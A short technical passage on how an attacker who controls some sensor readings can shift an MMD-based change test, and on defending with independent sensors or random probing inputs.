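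Someone who controls only some of the readings can still hide some changes. With a Gaussian kernel and 50 points per sample, each altered reading can move the MMD by up to 0.028, so five can lower it by up to 0.14. Schrab and Kim's corrected threshold does not help, because it is meant to limit false alarms and is higher than the ordinary one.

An engineer needs information that the attacker does not control, such as readings from a second sensor with a separate connection or a small random input that the attacker cannot predict. Readings prepared in advance will not contain the machine's response to that input, and a conditional test on states, inputs and next states can detect the mismatch. An attacker who observes the input in real time and knows the dynamics could still imitate the response and evade the test.
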